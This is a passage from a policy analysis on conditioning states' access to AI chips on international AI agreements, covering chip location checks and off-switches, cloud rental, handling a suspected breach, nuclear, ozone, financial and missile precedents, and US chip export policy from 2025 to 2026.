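The Act's sponsors address this objection with a clause stating that nothing in the Act directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or one that seriously weakens its cybersecurity. *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to critics by the CAIS Action Fund, one of the groups campaigning for the bill, concludes that the Act explicitly forbids kill switches. This overstates the clause, which does not forbid the department from requiring them under other powers. The next few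 lines of the Act leave those powers intact.

The CAIS Action Fund's claims about location checks are better supported. The checks would locate a chip to within about 50 miles, could not slow it down, and would not reveal what it was computing. The group adds that companies would hold the location data and tell the government only about credible signs of diversion or tampering. But the June text would let the department keep its own record of every exported chip, so a foreign buyer could not count on that limit.

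Nvidia has since accepted tracking but still rejects remote control. At first, its fleet-management software was optional. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced a requirement for cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. They would have to use a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which confirms the identity and location of chips for American audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. This is only a small share of the world's AI chips. According to the same article, Nvidia will also make physical checks but has not disclosed any penalties.

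Buyers may distrust even a chip that only reports its location. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible backdoors in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. Chinese officials warned the company against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. Beijing also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, which gave it another reason to raise doubts about the H20. The worry is still reasonable, because a buyer cannot easily prove that a complicated foreign chip has no hidden function, and American politicians were openly discussing whether to add one.

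A buyer of chips with a real off-switch would know that its hospitals, banks and perhaps its army depended on a foreign government's continued approval. That government might use the switch in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. If a supplier of ordinary chips breaks its word, the buyer can still use the chips it has already received. An off-switch removes this protection. Ansari points out that the IAEA has no comparable power, because it works with the consent of member states and cannot shut down a reactor remotely.

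Some researchers would require several governments to approve before anyone could disable a chip. Suppose three governments must agree, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of supporting a justified shutdown and a 10 percent chance of supporting an unjustified one. Compared with one government deciding alone, the chance of an unjustified shutdown falls from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, but the chance of a justified one also falls, from 90 percent to 73 percent. Three close allies of the supplier would protect the buyer much less, since they would tend to vote together. Ansari rates such shared control of training runs as speculative, and remote disabling as politically speculative because many states would see it as a threat to their sovereignty.

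### Renting instead of owning

Cloud access gives a supplier nearly as much control as an off-switch would, without any new technology. The data centre's owner already records how many chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much power, because it needs the figures for billing. It can also close an account in minutes. Ansari rates both the record-keeping and the ability to cut off customers as currently deployable.

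The supplier has the most control when the machines are outside the customer's country. If an American company runs a data centre inside the customer's country, the government there could seize it and might then keep the chips running, at least until they needed repairs or new software.

Most states will be using machines located abroad anyway. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the kind of graphics processors used for AI. Gomes argues that falling prices will not end this dependence, because a country that uses AI through foreign services still sends its data through foreign companies. If access is too restricted, users may turn to unofficial channels where nobody can check what they do. Gomes thinks monitored clouds with subsidised access would keep more users where their activity can be checked,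 but prefers safeguards in the hardware, overseen by an international body.

A supplier could also let a state own some chips and rent others. A basic AI service for 10 million people would need about 1,200 chips, according to the calculation in the last section. A state could own that many and rent the thousands it needs for training. If the state broke its commitments, the supplier could end the training at once while public services continued. Because losing access would do less harm, the state would risk less by joining, and the supplier would find it easier to carry out its threat. The arrangement would be less suitable for a state that needs AI agents for its whole population, because it would have to own far more chips.

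### One suspected breach, step by step

Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what should happen next. In a hypothetical case that shows why this matters, a member state has a data centre with 30,000 registered chips and receives another 2,500 each month. Then 2,000 of the registered chips suddenly stop responding to location checks.

Most alarms from a single check will probably be false. Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 data centres, of which 10 are breaking the rules. A check that catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the compliant ones produces about 59 alarms, of which only 9, or 15 percent, are correct. A supplier that imposed sanctions after the first alarm would therefore mostly punish innocent states. If a second check is equally accurate and makes errors for unrelated reasons, about three quarters of the sites flagged by both are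 breaking the rules.

The operator therefore gets a few days to explain, since a network cable may have failed or staff may have moved the chips to another hall. If the explanation does not hold up, inspectors visit and count the chips. Meanwhile, the supplier can hold back the next 2,500 chips. This keeps the possible loss from growing and does little damage if the alarm is false.

Suppose the inspectors find that the 2,000 chips are gone. Whoever makes the compliance finding has to decide whether the state broke its commitments or a company deceived the state. If officials helped to move the chips, suspending the state's access is the obvious response. If a manager sold them secretly and the government prosecutes him, the state may have done what the agreement requires. Punishing it anyway would give other governments a reason to hide such cases.

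States that have done nothing wrong can also come under suspicion. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* reports that, after a smuggling case involving servers from the American company Super Micro, two US senators urged the government in March 2026 to consider pausing all active licences for advanced Nvidia chips destined for China and for intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. Such reactions lower p, the chance in the joining condition that a member gets its chips. If p fell from 0.9 to 0.7 in the first example of that condition, the value of better access would fall from 7 to 5.

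Taking a few weeks to investigate does little harm when chips are missing, but it can do a lot when the suspected violation is a forbidden training run. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in 2026, would give officials up to 60 days to open a formal investigation after a credible whistleblower report, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. That may be fast enough for smuggling, which is what the bill covers. But the 30,000 chips in the example would complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 39 days, so the state could have copied the finished model to other machines before the investigation opened, and suspending its access later would not undo that.

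An agreement on training would therefore need a quick temporary measure before the compliance finding. Inspectors might, for example, be allowed to pause one large job for a week while they examine it. If they are wrong, the operator loses a week of computing, and the supplier or the members could compensate it. Stopping deliveries would not help, because the state already has the chips it needs. Today, only cloud providers that can cut off access and inspectors with authority to halt a job could act in time.

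The last step is restoring access. To regain it, the state might recover the missing chips, punish those responsible and accept more frequent inspections for a year. It has little reason to do so unless the suppliers have said in advance what will end the suspension and by when they will decide. Even then, the delay sets the state back. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, a delivery that arrives six months late provides a share of the world's new computing power about 37 percent smaller than if it had arrived on time. To restore the position of a state suspended by mistake for six months, the suppliers would have to deliver about 58 percent more computing power than they had withheld.

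## Did trade in other technologies draw states into treaties?

No international agreement yet gives states access to chips in exchange for limits on AI, so the best evidence on whether such an offer would work comes from other fields. Governments have made access to nuclear technology, ozone-depleting chemicals, international banking and rocket technology depend on common rules. Many states accepted the rules in all four cases, but this alone is weak evidence that access persuaded them, because a state that never wanted nuclear weapons gives up almost nothing by signing a treaty against them, whatever suppliers offer. The informative cases are those in which a state gave up something it wanted, or refused to and got access anyway.

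### Nuclear trade

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them and commits all other members not to acquire them. Article III requires members without nuclear weapons to let the IAEA check that they do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It also forbids members to sell such material, or equipment for processing it, to any state without nuclear weapons unless these checks, called safeguards, cover the material. Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the more advanced members to help the others obtain it.

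Article III of the NPT did not stop members from selling to states outside the treaty. A non-party could buy a reactor if it accepted safeguards on that reactor, and could still run plants it had built itself without safeguards. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017), the United States closed this gap for its own exports in 1978, when it began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group followed in 1992. For more than two decades, then, q in the joining condition was low, because a state could stay out of the NPT and still buy from some suppliers.

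Nearly every state joined the NPT anyway. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Nuclear trade cannot explain most states' decisions to join. Miller counts 31 countries with working nuclear energy programmes in 2017, including India and Pakistan, so fewer than 30 of the treaty's roughly 190 members were using the main technology it promised. Others received technical aid from the IAEA, for example for medicine and farming, but states qualify for this aid by joining the IAEA, which India and Pakistan have done without signing the NPT. O'Keefe adds that some in the Global South feel such aid programmes have fallen short of their aims.

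South Korea is a better test, because it wanted both reactors and weapons. In the early 1970s it began a secret weapons programme and arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. It also hoped to buy power reactors from Canada and the United States, and both countries pressed it to ratify the NPT, which it did in 1975. In 1976 it gave up the French plant after Washington threatened to withhold financing for a reactor. Washington also hinted that the military alliance was at risk, so it is impossible to say how much the reactors contributed. Miller lists five countries to which the United States opposed exports of reprocessing or enrichment technology in the 1970s: South Korea, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan and Taiwan. In each case Washington at least partly succeeded in preventing the sale or tightening the safeguards.

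North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 because the Soviet Union made membership a condition for supplying power reactors, but the offer achieved very little else. By then North Korea had been building its own reactor for about five years. The Soviet reactors never arrived, and North Korea put off a safeguards agreement until 1992. According to Miller, the IAEA then concluded that the country had probably already made enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

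### Did the reward make weapons more likely?

Supplying nuclear technology as a reward for restraint may help the recipient build the weapons that the treaty forbids. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested this with more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. States that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building weapons, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of help that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, and Fuhrmann concludes that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

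Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's own aid projects since 1972. Aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which covers making reactor fuel and dealing with it after use, was associated with decisions to seek nuclear weapons. They describe the effect as substantial and statistically significant.

Miller looks at power programmes instead and finds no significant increase in the risk. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries, including Japan, Sweden and both Germanys, had a power reactor running or under construction and never pursued weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons from 1954 on, only five had started a power programme first, and only Argentina had a reactor running. Five more, including South Korea and France, began their weapons programmes before they had reactors.

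A raw comparison looks less favourable to nuclear power. Five of the 33 countries that started with a power programme (15 percent) went on to seek weapons, against 12 of roughly 160 others (about 8 percent). But these figures are weak evidence of whether a power programme makes a country more likely to seek weapons, because countries able to build a power reactor are usually also richer and more industrialised, and so better placed to attempt a bomb.

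Miller attributes the weak link to politics. Reactors, foreign contracts and safeguards give intelligence agencies more to watch, and a country that depends on imported fuel loses more if suppliers impose sanctions. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civilian cooperation may often hamper the growth of a developing country's capacity to build weapons.

These findings conflict less than they seem, because the studies count different things. A country can learn a lot from a research reactor or a training course without depending on foreign fuel. It then gains the knowledge that worries Fuhrmann but avoids the exposure to sanctions that Miller sees as a restraint. The direction of causation is also uncertain, since a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to ask for civilian help. The underlying risk of a state starting a weapons programme was also small. Seventeen programmes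 began between 1954 and 2009, when there were about 140 states in an average year, so roughly 0.2 percent of states started one in any given year. Even if aid doubled that rate, the great majority of recipients would never have started one.

For chips, the result on fuel-cycle aid is probably the most useful. Like fuel-cycle technology, chipmaking machines let a state make what it would otherwise have to import. The evidence therefore supports designs that restrict the machines more tightly than the chips, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does. It also suggests that suppliers should watch for secret programmes. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium in secret. In a 1983 report quoted by Miller, the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and expected any future one to depend on a foreign reactor. A state planning a forbidden training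 run would likewise have reason to keep it out of its declared data centres.

### India's exemption

India refused to join the NPT and in 1974 exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting states set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. Once the group required safeguards on all of a buyer's facilities, India could import very little nuclear technology or fuel.

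In 2005 the United States offered to reopen civil nuclear trade with India, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its requirement for safeguards on all nuclear facilities. In return, India separated its civilian facilities from its military ones and agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under safeguards. It also promised to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and to tighten its export controls. It kept its weapons, left its military facilities closed to inspectors and did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

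Supporters of the deal argued, fairly, that India had not spread nuclear technology to others and that safeguards on 14 reactors were better than safeguards on a handful. The deal also served American interests that had little to do with weapons control, mainly a closer partnership with India as China grew stronger. Pakistan wanted the same exemption and did not get it, although China kept building reactors there.

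Three decades of restrictions had therefore failed to bring India into the treaty, and they ended when the most powerful supplier changed its policy. A large state considering whether to refuse an AI agreement could infer that it too might eventually be exempted, and estimate q accordingly. India was allowed to buy nuclear supplies without accepting the treaty's central demand, whereas under the certification plan of Trager and colleagues, a state could comply and still be refused chips.

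The UAE, by contrast, gave up enrichment and reprocessing in 2009 in exchange for nuclear cooperation with the United States. American officials came to call these terms the "gold standard", and *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary 2012) lists them among several proposals to limit the spread of fuel-making plants. The UAE had no such plants and little economic reason to build any, so it gave up only the option of building them. It also secured the right to ask for new terms if the United States later gave a neighbour a better deal. Chip buyers could ask for the same clause, and a supplier that offered one state better terms could then face requests from others to renegotiate.

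### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires its members to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Members also had to stop importing the originally listed chemicals from non-members in 1990 and, after an amendment, stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. Countries that made CFCs would therefore lose export customers if they stayed out, and countries that relied on imports would lose suppliers.

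Poorer members got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund to pay the poorer members' additional costs. China and India had held back until then, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for the alternatives. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every member of the United Nations has since joined.

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives the trade restrictions much of the credit. When the treaty had few members, an outsider could still trade with most of the world. Each new member cut outsiders off from more trade, until the remaining countries wanted to join because the others had. The stronger design of Trager and colleagues, which makes trade restrictions a condition of certification, relies on the same effect.

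The timing cannot show how much the restrictions contributed, because the import ban took effect in the same year that governments agreed on the fund. China and India had asked for money, which suggests that the fund mattered to them. The United States probably would have joined without either the restrictions or the fund. Its Environmental Protection Agency had estimated that the health benefits of cutting CFCs would far exceed the costs, and the American company DuPont, the largest producer, was already working on substitutes.

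Substitutes also made joining easy, because members could soon replace the chemicals they were giving up and refusing to sell to outsiders. Under most of the AI proposals, by contrast, members would keep using chips that non-parties could not buy. This gives states more reason to join, but it may also make excluded states more resentful.

The Protocol lets members trade with a non-party if they find that it is following the rules. Taiwan cannot join because most governments do not recognise it as a state, but it has carried out the Protocol's phase-outs from outside. A chip agreement would need a similar clause, since a Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

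### Lists of states that banks should distrust

The Group of Seven, a club of large, rich democracies, founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering, and later added terrorist financing. FATF reviews countries' laws and publishes the names of those that fall short. Its current "grey list" covers countries that have agreed to fix their shortcomings under closer monitoring, and its "black list" covers those against which it calls for stronger measures. FATF has no treaty and withholds nothing itself, but banks then check transactions with listed countries more closely, charge more for them or stop handling them.

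The pressure on a listed country can be severe. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 International Monetary Fund paper, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against terrorist financing. She traces much of the effect to banks moving money away from listed states.

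Of the four precedents, the FATF's listing of countries provides the most direct evidence that a threat to access changed what governments did. But the FATF lists countries because their laws are weak, so these countries have the most left to change, and some would have passed the laws eventually anyway. Laws are also much easier to count than enforcement, and a parliament can adopt a model statute in a few weeks without training any investigators. The International AI Organization that Trager and colleagues propose, partly based on the FATF, would also be tempted to certify states for their written laws rather than their enforcement.

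Iran and North Korea have spent years on the black list. Other sanctions had already cut them off from most foreign banks and would have stayed in place even if they had reformed. In the joining condition, such a state is almost sure to be denied access if it refuses, but it expects little access even if it complies.

The FATF also gives listed countries a way to get off the list, and several of the chip proposals have no comparable process. It agrees a plan with each grey-listed country, checks progress and removes it from the list once the country has carried out the plan. All 23 countries and territories on the FATF's first lists, from 2000 and 2001, had come off by late 2006.

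Its enforcement method would be harder to copy for chips. Banks often drop customers in a small listed country without being ordered to, because they lose little business and avoid the risk of a large fine. A chipmaker would lose a valuable sale, so governments would have to forbid it, which they can already do through export licences.

### Missiles and space rockets

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can be modified to carry a warhead to another continent. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the Group of Seven created in 1987, therefore restricts exports of both space rockets and missiles. Members have a strong presumption against exporting complete systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The regime is an understanding between governments rather than a treaty. It has no inspectors and does not oblige members to sell, even to each other.

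Several states gave up missile programmes before they joined the Missile Technology Control Regime. Argentina cancelled its Condor II missile in 1991 and joined in 1993. South Africa ended its work on long-range rockets and joined in 1995. Both hoped for better access to space technology. But both also had new governments that wanted good relations with the United States for many other reasons, including debt relief for Argentina and an end to isolation for South Africa. Dinshaw Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* (2003) credits the regime with helping to stop or slow several such programmes, but not those of the most determined states, such as North Korea.

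Brazil joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1995 and kept its satellite launcher. It had expected membership to bring foreign technology for the launcher, but the United States continued to oppose such help. Membership made Brazil's purchases somewhat easier but did not secure the launcher technology, which it wanted most, so p was well below 1 in this case.

Other explanations are less plausible in Russia's case. In the early 1990s, its space agency had a contract to supply India with powerful rocket engines and the technology to build them. The United States objected and imposed sanctions. In 1993, Russia agreed to deliver the engines but withhold the technology. Around the same time, the United States opened its commercial launch market to Russian rockets and brought Russia into the space station programme, with a $400 million contract. Russia had been unwilling to change the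 sale until then, and it badly needed the money.

The refusal set India back about two decades, because it had to develop the engine itself. India first flew the engine successfully in 2014. When it joined the regime two years later, it no longer needed foreign suppliers for that engine.

### Where access made a difference

| Case | What the state did | Did access matter? |
|---|---|---|
| **Most NPT members** | Joined without a nuclear power programme | Probably little; few had plans for weapons |
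| **South Korea, 1975–76** | Ratified the NPT and gave up a reprocessing plant | Probably, together with the military alliance |
| **North Korea, 1985** | Joined the NPT and continued its secret programme | For the signature only |
| **India, 2008** | Accepted some safeguards but stayed outside the NPT | For the safeguards, but not for membership |
| **China and India, early 1990s** | Joined the Montreal Protocol | Probably; the fund and trade ban are hard to separate |
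| **Countries on the FATF's lists** | Passed laws against terrorist financing | Yes for laws, less clearly for enforcement |
| **Argentina and South Africa, 1990s** | Ended missile programmes | Somewhat, alongside wider political change |
| **Russia, 1993** | Withheld rocket technology from India | Very probably |

Access worked best as an incentive when suppliers asked for something specific, such as a cancelled plant, a new law or a changed contract. An agreement that required a state to license its AI developers and register its chips would demand roughly as much. None of these cases shows a leading power accepting limits on its own most advanced technology to buy a foreign product. The NPT exempted the five recognised nuclear powers from its main prohibition, and members of the missile regime may keep their own missiles.

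Suppliers may also have achieved more than the record shows. When a threat works early, the state never starts the forbidden programme, so there is little evidence that the threat worked. Some of Miller's 28 countries may have considered the likely sanctions and given up the idea of seeking weapons before anyone outside noticed. In the record, they would look the same as countries that never wanted weapons.

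### How far are chips like uranium?

Belfield finds the comparison with nuclear energy appealing because training frontier AI requires scarce, expensive and visible equipment. As his count of makers showed, chip production is also more concentrated than the nuclear industry. Miller counts twelve countries that make fuel for light-water reactors, the most common type, and eleven of them belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. If suppliers of reactors and fuel could pressure South Korea, chip suppliers should be able to apply at least as much pressure while chip production remains this concentrated.

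Advanced chips have far more civilian uses than highly enriched uranium, which is used mainly in research reactors and the production of medical isotopes. Refusing a state highly enriched uranium therefore does almost no harm to an ordinary economy. Power reactors mostly use uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and a state would have to enrich it much further, typically to about 90 percent, to make a weapon. Inspectors can look for that further enrichment. Chips require no equivalent step, because the same hardware can serve hospitals and train a forbidden model. Refusing chips would do more economic harm, which makes access to them a stronger incentive, but much of that harm would fall on uses that nobody wanted to prevent. Suppliers would therefore find a refusal harder to justify and would receive more requests for exceptions.

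A stock of chips also falls behind newer ones within a few years, while weapons-grade uranium remains usable for many decades. But old chips still run, whereas a light-water reactor needs fresh fuel every one to two years, so a fuel cutoff eventually shuts it down unless the operator has a reserve.

The amount that inspectors must not lose track of is also less stable for chips than for uranium. For decades, the IAEA has treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as enough for a possible bomb. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability, so an agreement on chips would have to keep revising its limits, and each revision would give members a chance to renegotiate the agreement.

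Private companies design, own and rent out most AI chips. Companies also build nuclear reactors, but governments license each one, and construction takes years. A Chinese developer can use chips in Malaysia over the internet, which is not possible with a reactor. The IAEA makes safeguards agreements with governments, which account for the nuclear material on their territory. A government in a chip agreement would first have to find out what its companies and their foreign customers were computing. Frontier developers' secrets are also commercially valuable, so companies would resist inspections that their governments might have accepted.

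Chip inspectors may also have much less time to develop their methods than nuclear inspectors had. O'Keefe notes that nuclear inspection methods took decades to develop. The IAEA opened in 1957, but its member states did not approve a model agreement giving inspectors much wider access to undeclared sites until 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Suppliers of nuclear technology kept significant control over it during those forty years. Chip suppliers may lose their control within a few years, so an agreement on chips would need working inspections far sooner.

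## What has Washington asked of buyers of AI chips?

The United States has bargained over AI chips more widely than any other supplier state, so its record since January 2025 is the closest thing to a real test of conditional access. In less than two years, Washington has announced and dropped one worldwide licensing scheme, drafted and withdrawn a second, made separate deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and started requiring licences for five more countries. Almost all the conditions it has published concern security or alignment with the United States.

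### A quota for most of the world

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule gave eighteen allies almost free access, set quotas for a large middle group, and applied a presumption of denial to China, Russia and about twenty other countries. According to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, BIS would presume approval for each country with a quota until its purchases for 2025 to 2027 reached 790 million units of total processing performance, and presume denial after that. That cap equals about 50,000 H100s, the figure given in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

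Buyers in a country with a quota could get more chips in three ways:

- **Small orders.** A buyer could import up to about 1,700 H100s without a licence, and these did not count towards the quota, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.
- **A government agreement.** The White House offered to double the quota, to 100,000 chips, for a government that brought its export controls, clean energy policy and technology security into line with those of the United States.
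- **Approved companies.** A company that met American security requirements could buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips over two years, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported.

One company with strong security could therefore bring a country more than six times as many extra chips as its government could by signing an agreement. The officials who wrote the rule apparently trusted security they could check at a data centre more than a government's promises.

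The quota was also the same for every country, whatever its population. A basic AI service for 10 million people needs about 1,200 chips, by the calculation in the section on the suppliers' hold. Portugal, which has about that many people, could have run one with a small fraction of its quota. India, with about 1.45 billion people, would have needed about 174,000 chips, well above even the doubled quota, and would have had to rely on approved companies for the rest.

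The rule came closer to a safety agreement than anything Washington has offered since. The dangers it targeted included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that access depended on "safety and security mitigations". The White House also described the government agreements as a way to build shared values on developing and using AI. But the three policy areas it listed for those agreements did not include testing models or licensing developers. Apart from requiring approved companies to make a promise on human rights, the rule was meant to prevent dangerous uses of AI by controlling who held the chips. It also controlled exports of certain closed model weights, for much the same reason.

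### Objections, then rescission

The rule set quotas for 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland and Portugal. On the day of the announcement, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy American chips without limits. Polish ministers objected that Washington had left a close NATO ally out of the group without quotas. Silicon Republic's *US announces new export rule to curb misuse of AI chips* lists Israel, another close partner, among the countries with limited access.

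CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* predicted that such countries would react bitterly, but treated what they would do afterwards as the greater concern. Governments that had tolerated American controls while they were aimed at China might now see that Washington could use them against anyone. Rich countries with ambitions in AI would resent being "deliberately kept a generation behind the frontier". This was an analyst's forecast, and the rule did not last long enough to test it.

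BIS (2025) gave companies 120 days, until 15 May, to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule (BIS, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Countries with a quota were freed from it without having promised anything. A government that had hurried to sign an agreement would have changed its export controls to raise a limit that never applied.

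The rescission was only an announcement, however, and the rule's worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the rule of November 2026 formally removed it. Until then, exporters had to rely on BIS guidance about which parts it would enforce. In July 2026, BIS said it was enforcing the requirement only for certain groups of countries and for companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed state. A company in Brazil, for example, could buy chips without a licence only because BIS had chosen not to enforce the requirement there.

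### G42 changes sides

The strongest evidence that chips can change a buyer's conduct dates from 2023 and early 2024. During 2023, American officials pressed G42 over its ties to China. That December, its chief executive said the company would phase out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, and in April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it and took a seat on its board.

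G42 gave up something valuable that Washington had asked it to give up, and it took a real risk by doing so before it could buy large numbers of chips. It is less clear how far the change went beyond the company. According to press reports at the time, some of its Chinese investments passed to another Abu Dhabi fund. Besides better prospects of getting chips, G42 gained Microsoft's money and technology, which gave it other reasons to change sides.

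### The Gulf deals

President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025, the same week his administration announced the end of the Diffusion Rule. The UAE agreed on the Abu Dhabi campus and the plan for 500,000 chips a year. Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, announced large orders of Nvidia chips, and the kingdom promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, a figure it later raised to almost $1 trillion.

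The US government approved exports of thousands of advanced chips to the UAE in November 2025, months after the deal, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026). On 8 May 2026, almost a year after the deal, the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced that the first batch had arrived. Microsoft had already brought some Nvidia chips into the country under earlier licences.

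Khaleej Times reports that the approval depended on security assurances and on a "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of chip safeguards that the UAE operates under joint oversight with the United States. According to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026), the assurances that nobody else would obtain the chips were a vital part of the American decision.

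The UAE's licences also require it to invest a dollar in AI infrastructure in the United States for every dollar it spends on AI infrastructure at home. The buyer owns the American investment and can earn a return on it, so Tom's Hardware exaggerates the cost when it argues that such a term doubles the price of the hardware. If a state invests $10 billion and earns two percentage points less than it would have elsewhere, the condition costs it $200 million a year. A rich Gulf state can afford this much more easily than a poorer country that would have to borrow the $10 billion.

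The investment condition is best classed as an alignment term because it ties the buyer's money to the American economy, though it is also part of the price. It is separate from the UAE's general promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That promise averages about $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual output, which is so much that the UAE could fall far short without anyone being able to show bad faith.

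### Chips after a war

The UAE's access improved most in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), the official text of the new rule, moved the country into a group of close partners and let three kinds of buyer import AI chips without a licence:

- **UAE government agencies**, including the armed forces but not state-owned companies.
- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42**, until 6 April 2027. After that they must have become American companies or apply to keep their status.
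- **Approved American companies and their subsidiaries.** Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists eight of them: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

BIS also promised to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company. Other companies in the UAE can ask for approval, and BIS considers American security and foreign policy interests and each applicant's compliance record. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls this process undefined. These companies therefore know roughly what BIS will consider, but there is no standard they can meet to guarantee approval.

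BIS gave mostly military and commercial reasons for the change. It cited the UAE's cooperation against Iran, its help in a recent American military operation, its investments in the United States and its export controls. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, reports that the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran and intercepted hundreds of missiles. After the war began, UAE officials pointed out to the White House that India had received better trade terms after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016, a status the UAE has held since 2024.

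Some of the UAE's influence may have come from business ties with the president's family. Four days before Trump's inauguration, investors including Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati national security adviser who controls G42, agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported $263 million in income from the sale. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, told Congress that he had not discussed the UAE's chips with the family or the company's executives.

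Other governments will find it hard to learn much from this case. The UAE had cut its ties with Chinese suppliers, improved its security, promised huge investments, fought beside the United States against Iran and done business with the president's family. Nobody outside the administration can tell how much each of these contributed. Emirati officials had lobbied for better access since the Biden years but got a warmer reception after the war started, which suggests that the war mattered a great deal. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out that being a good partner against Iran does not show that a country can keep a data centre secure.

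The July rule gave Saudi Arabia nothing comparable, although the kingdom had also promised to invest heavily in the United States.

### Selling the whole package

Washington has also tried to win buyers by making its technology easier to buy. In July 2025, Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of American companies offer foreign customers a complete package of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and the US government helps with finance and diplomacy. The Commerce Department invited proposals on 16 March 2026, according to *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai. The analysis describes American policy as following two tracks, closer review of large chip orders and active promotion of American technology.

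The programme encourages buyers to align with the United States but makes few explicit demands of them. A ministry that buys chips, models and applications from one American group will find it expensive to switch to a Chinese supplier later, even if it has not promised to stay. Because the packages include models and their security measures, Washington could also use them to spread safety standards. However, the order creating the programme presents it as a way to extend American leadership in AI and reduce dependence on rivals' technology.

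The two tracks can also undermine each other. Buyers know that a government helping its companies win customers abroad has less reason to refuse a sale.

### The draft rule of March 2026

In early March 2026, Reuters reported on a draft that would have replaced the Diffusion Rule. It would have required American approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, with conditions that became stricter as orders grew:

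| Size of order | Reported conditions |
|---|---|
| **Up to 1,000 GB300 chips** | A faster approval process |
| **Medium-sized orders** | Approval in advance, disclosure of business activities and possible inspections by American officials |
| **Up to 100,000 chips for a foreign company** | Assurances between governments |
| **200,000 chips or more** | Investment in American data centres or security guarantees |

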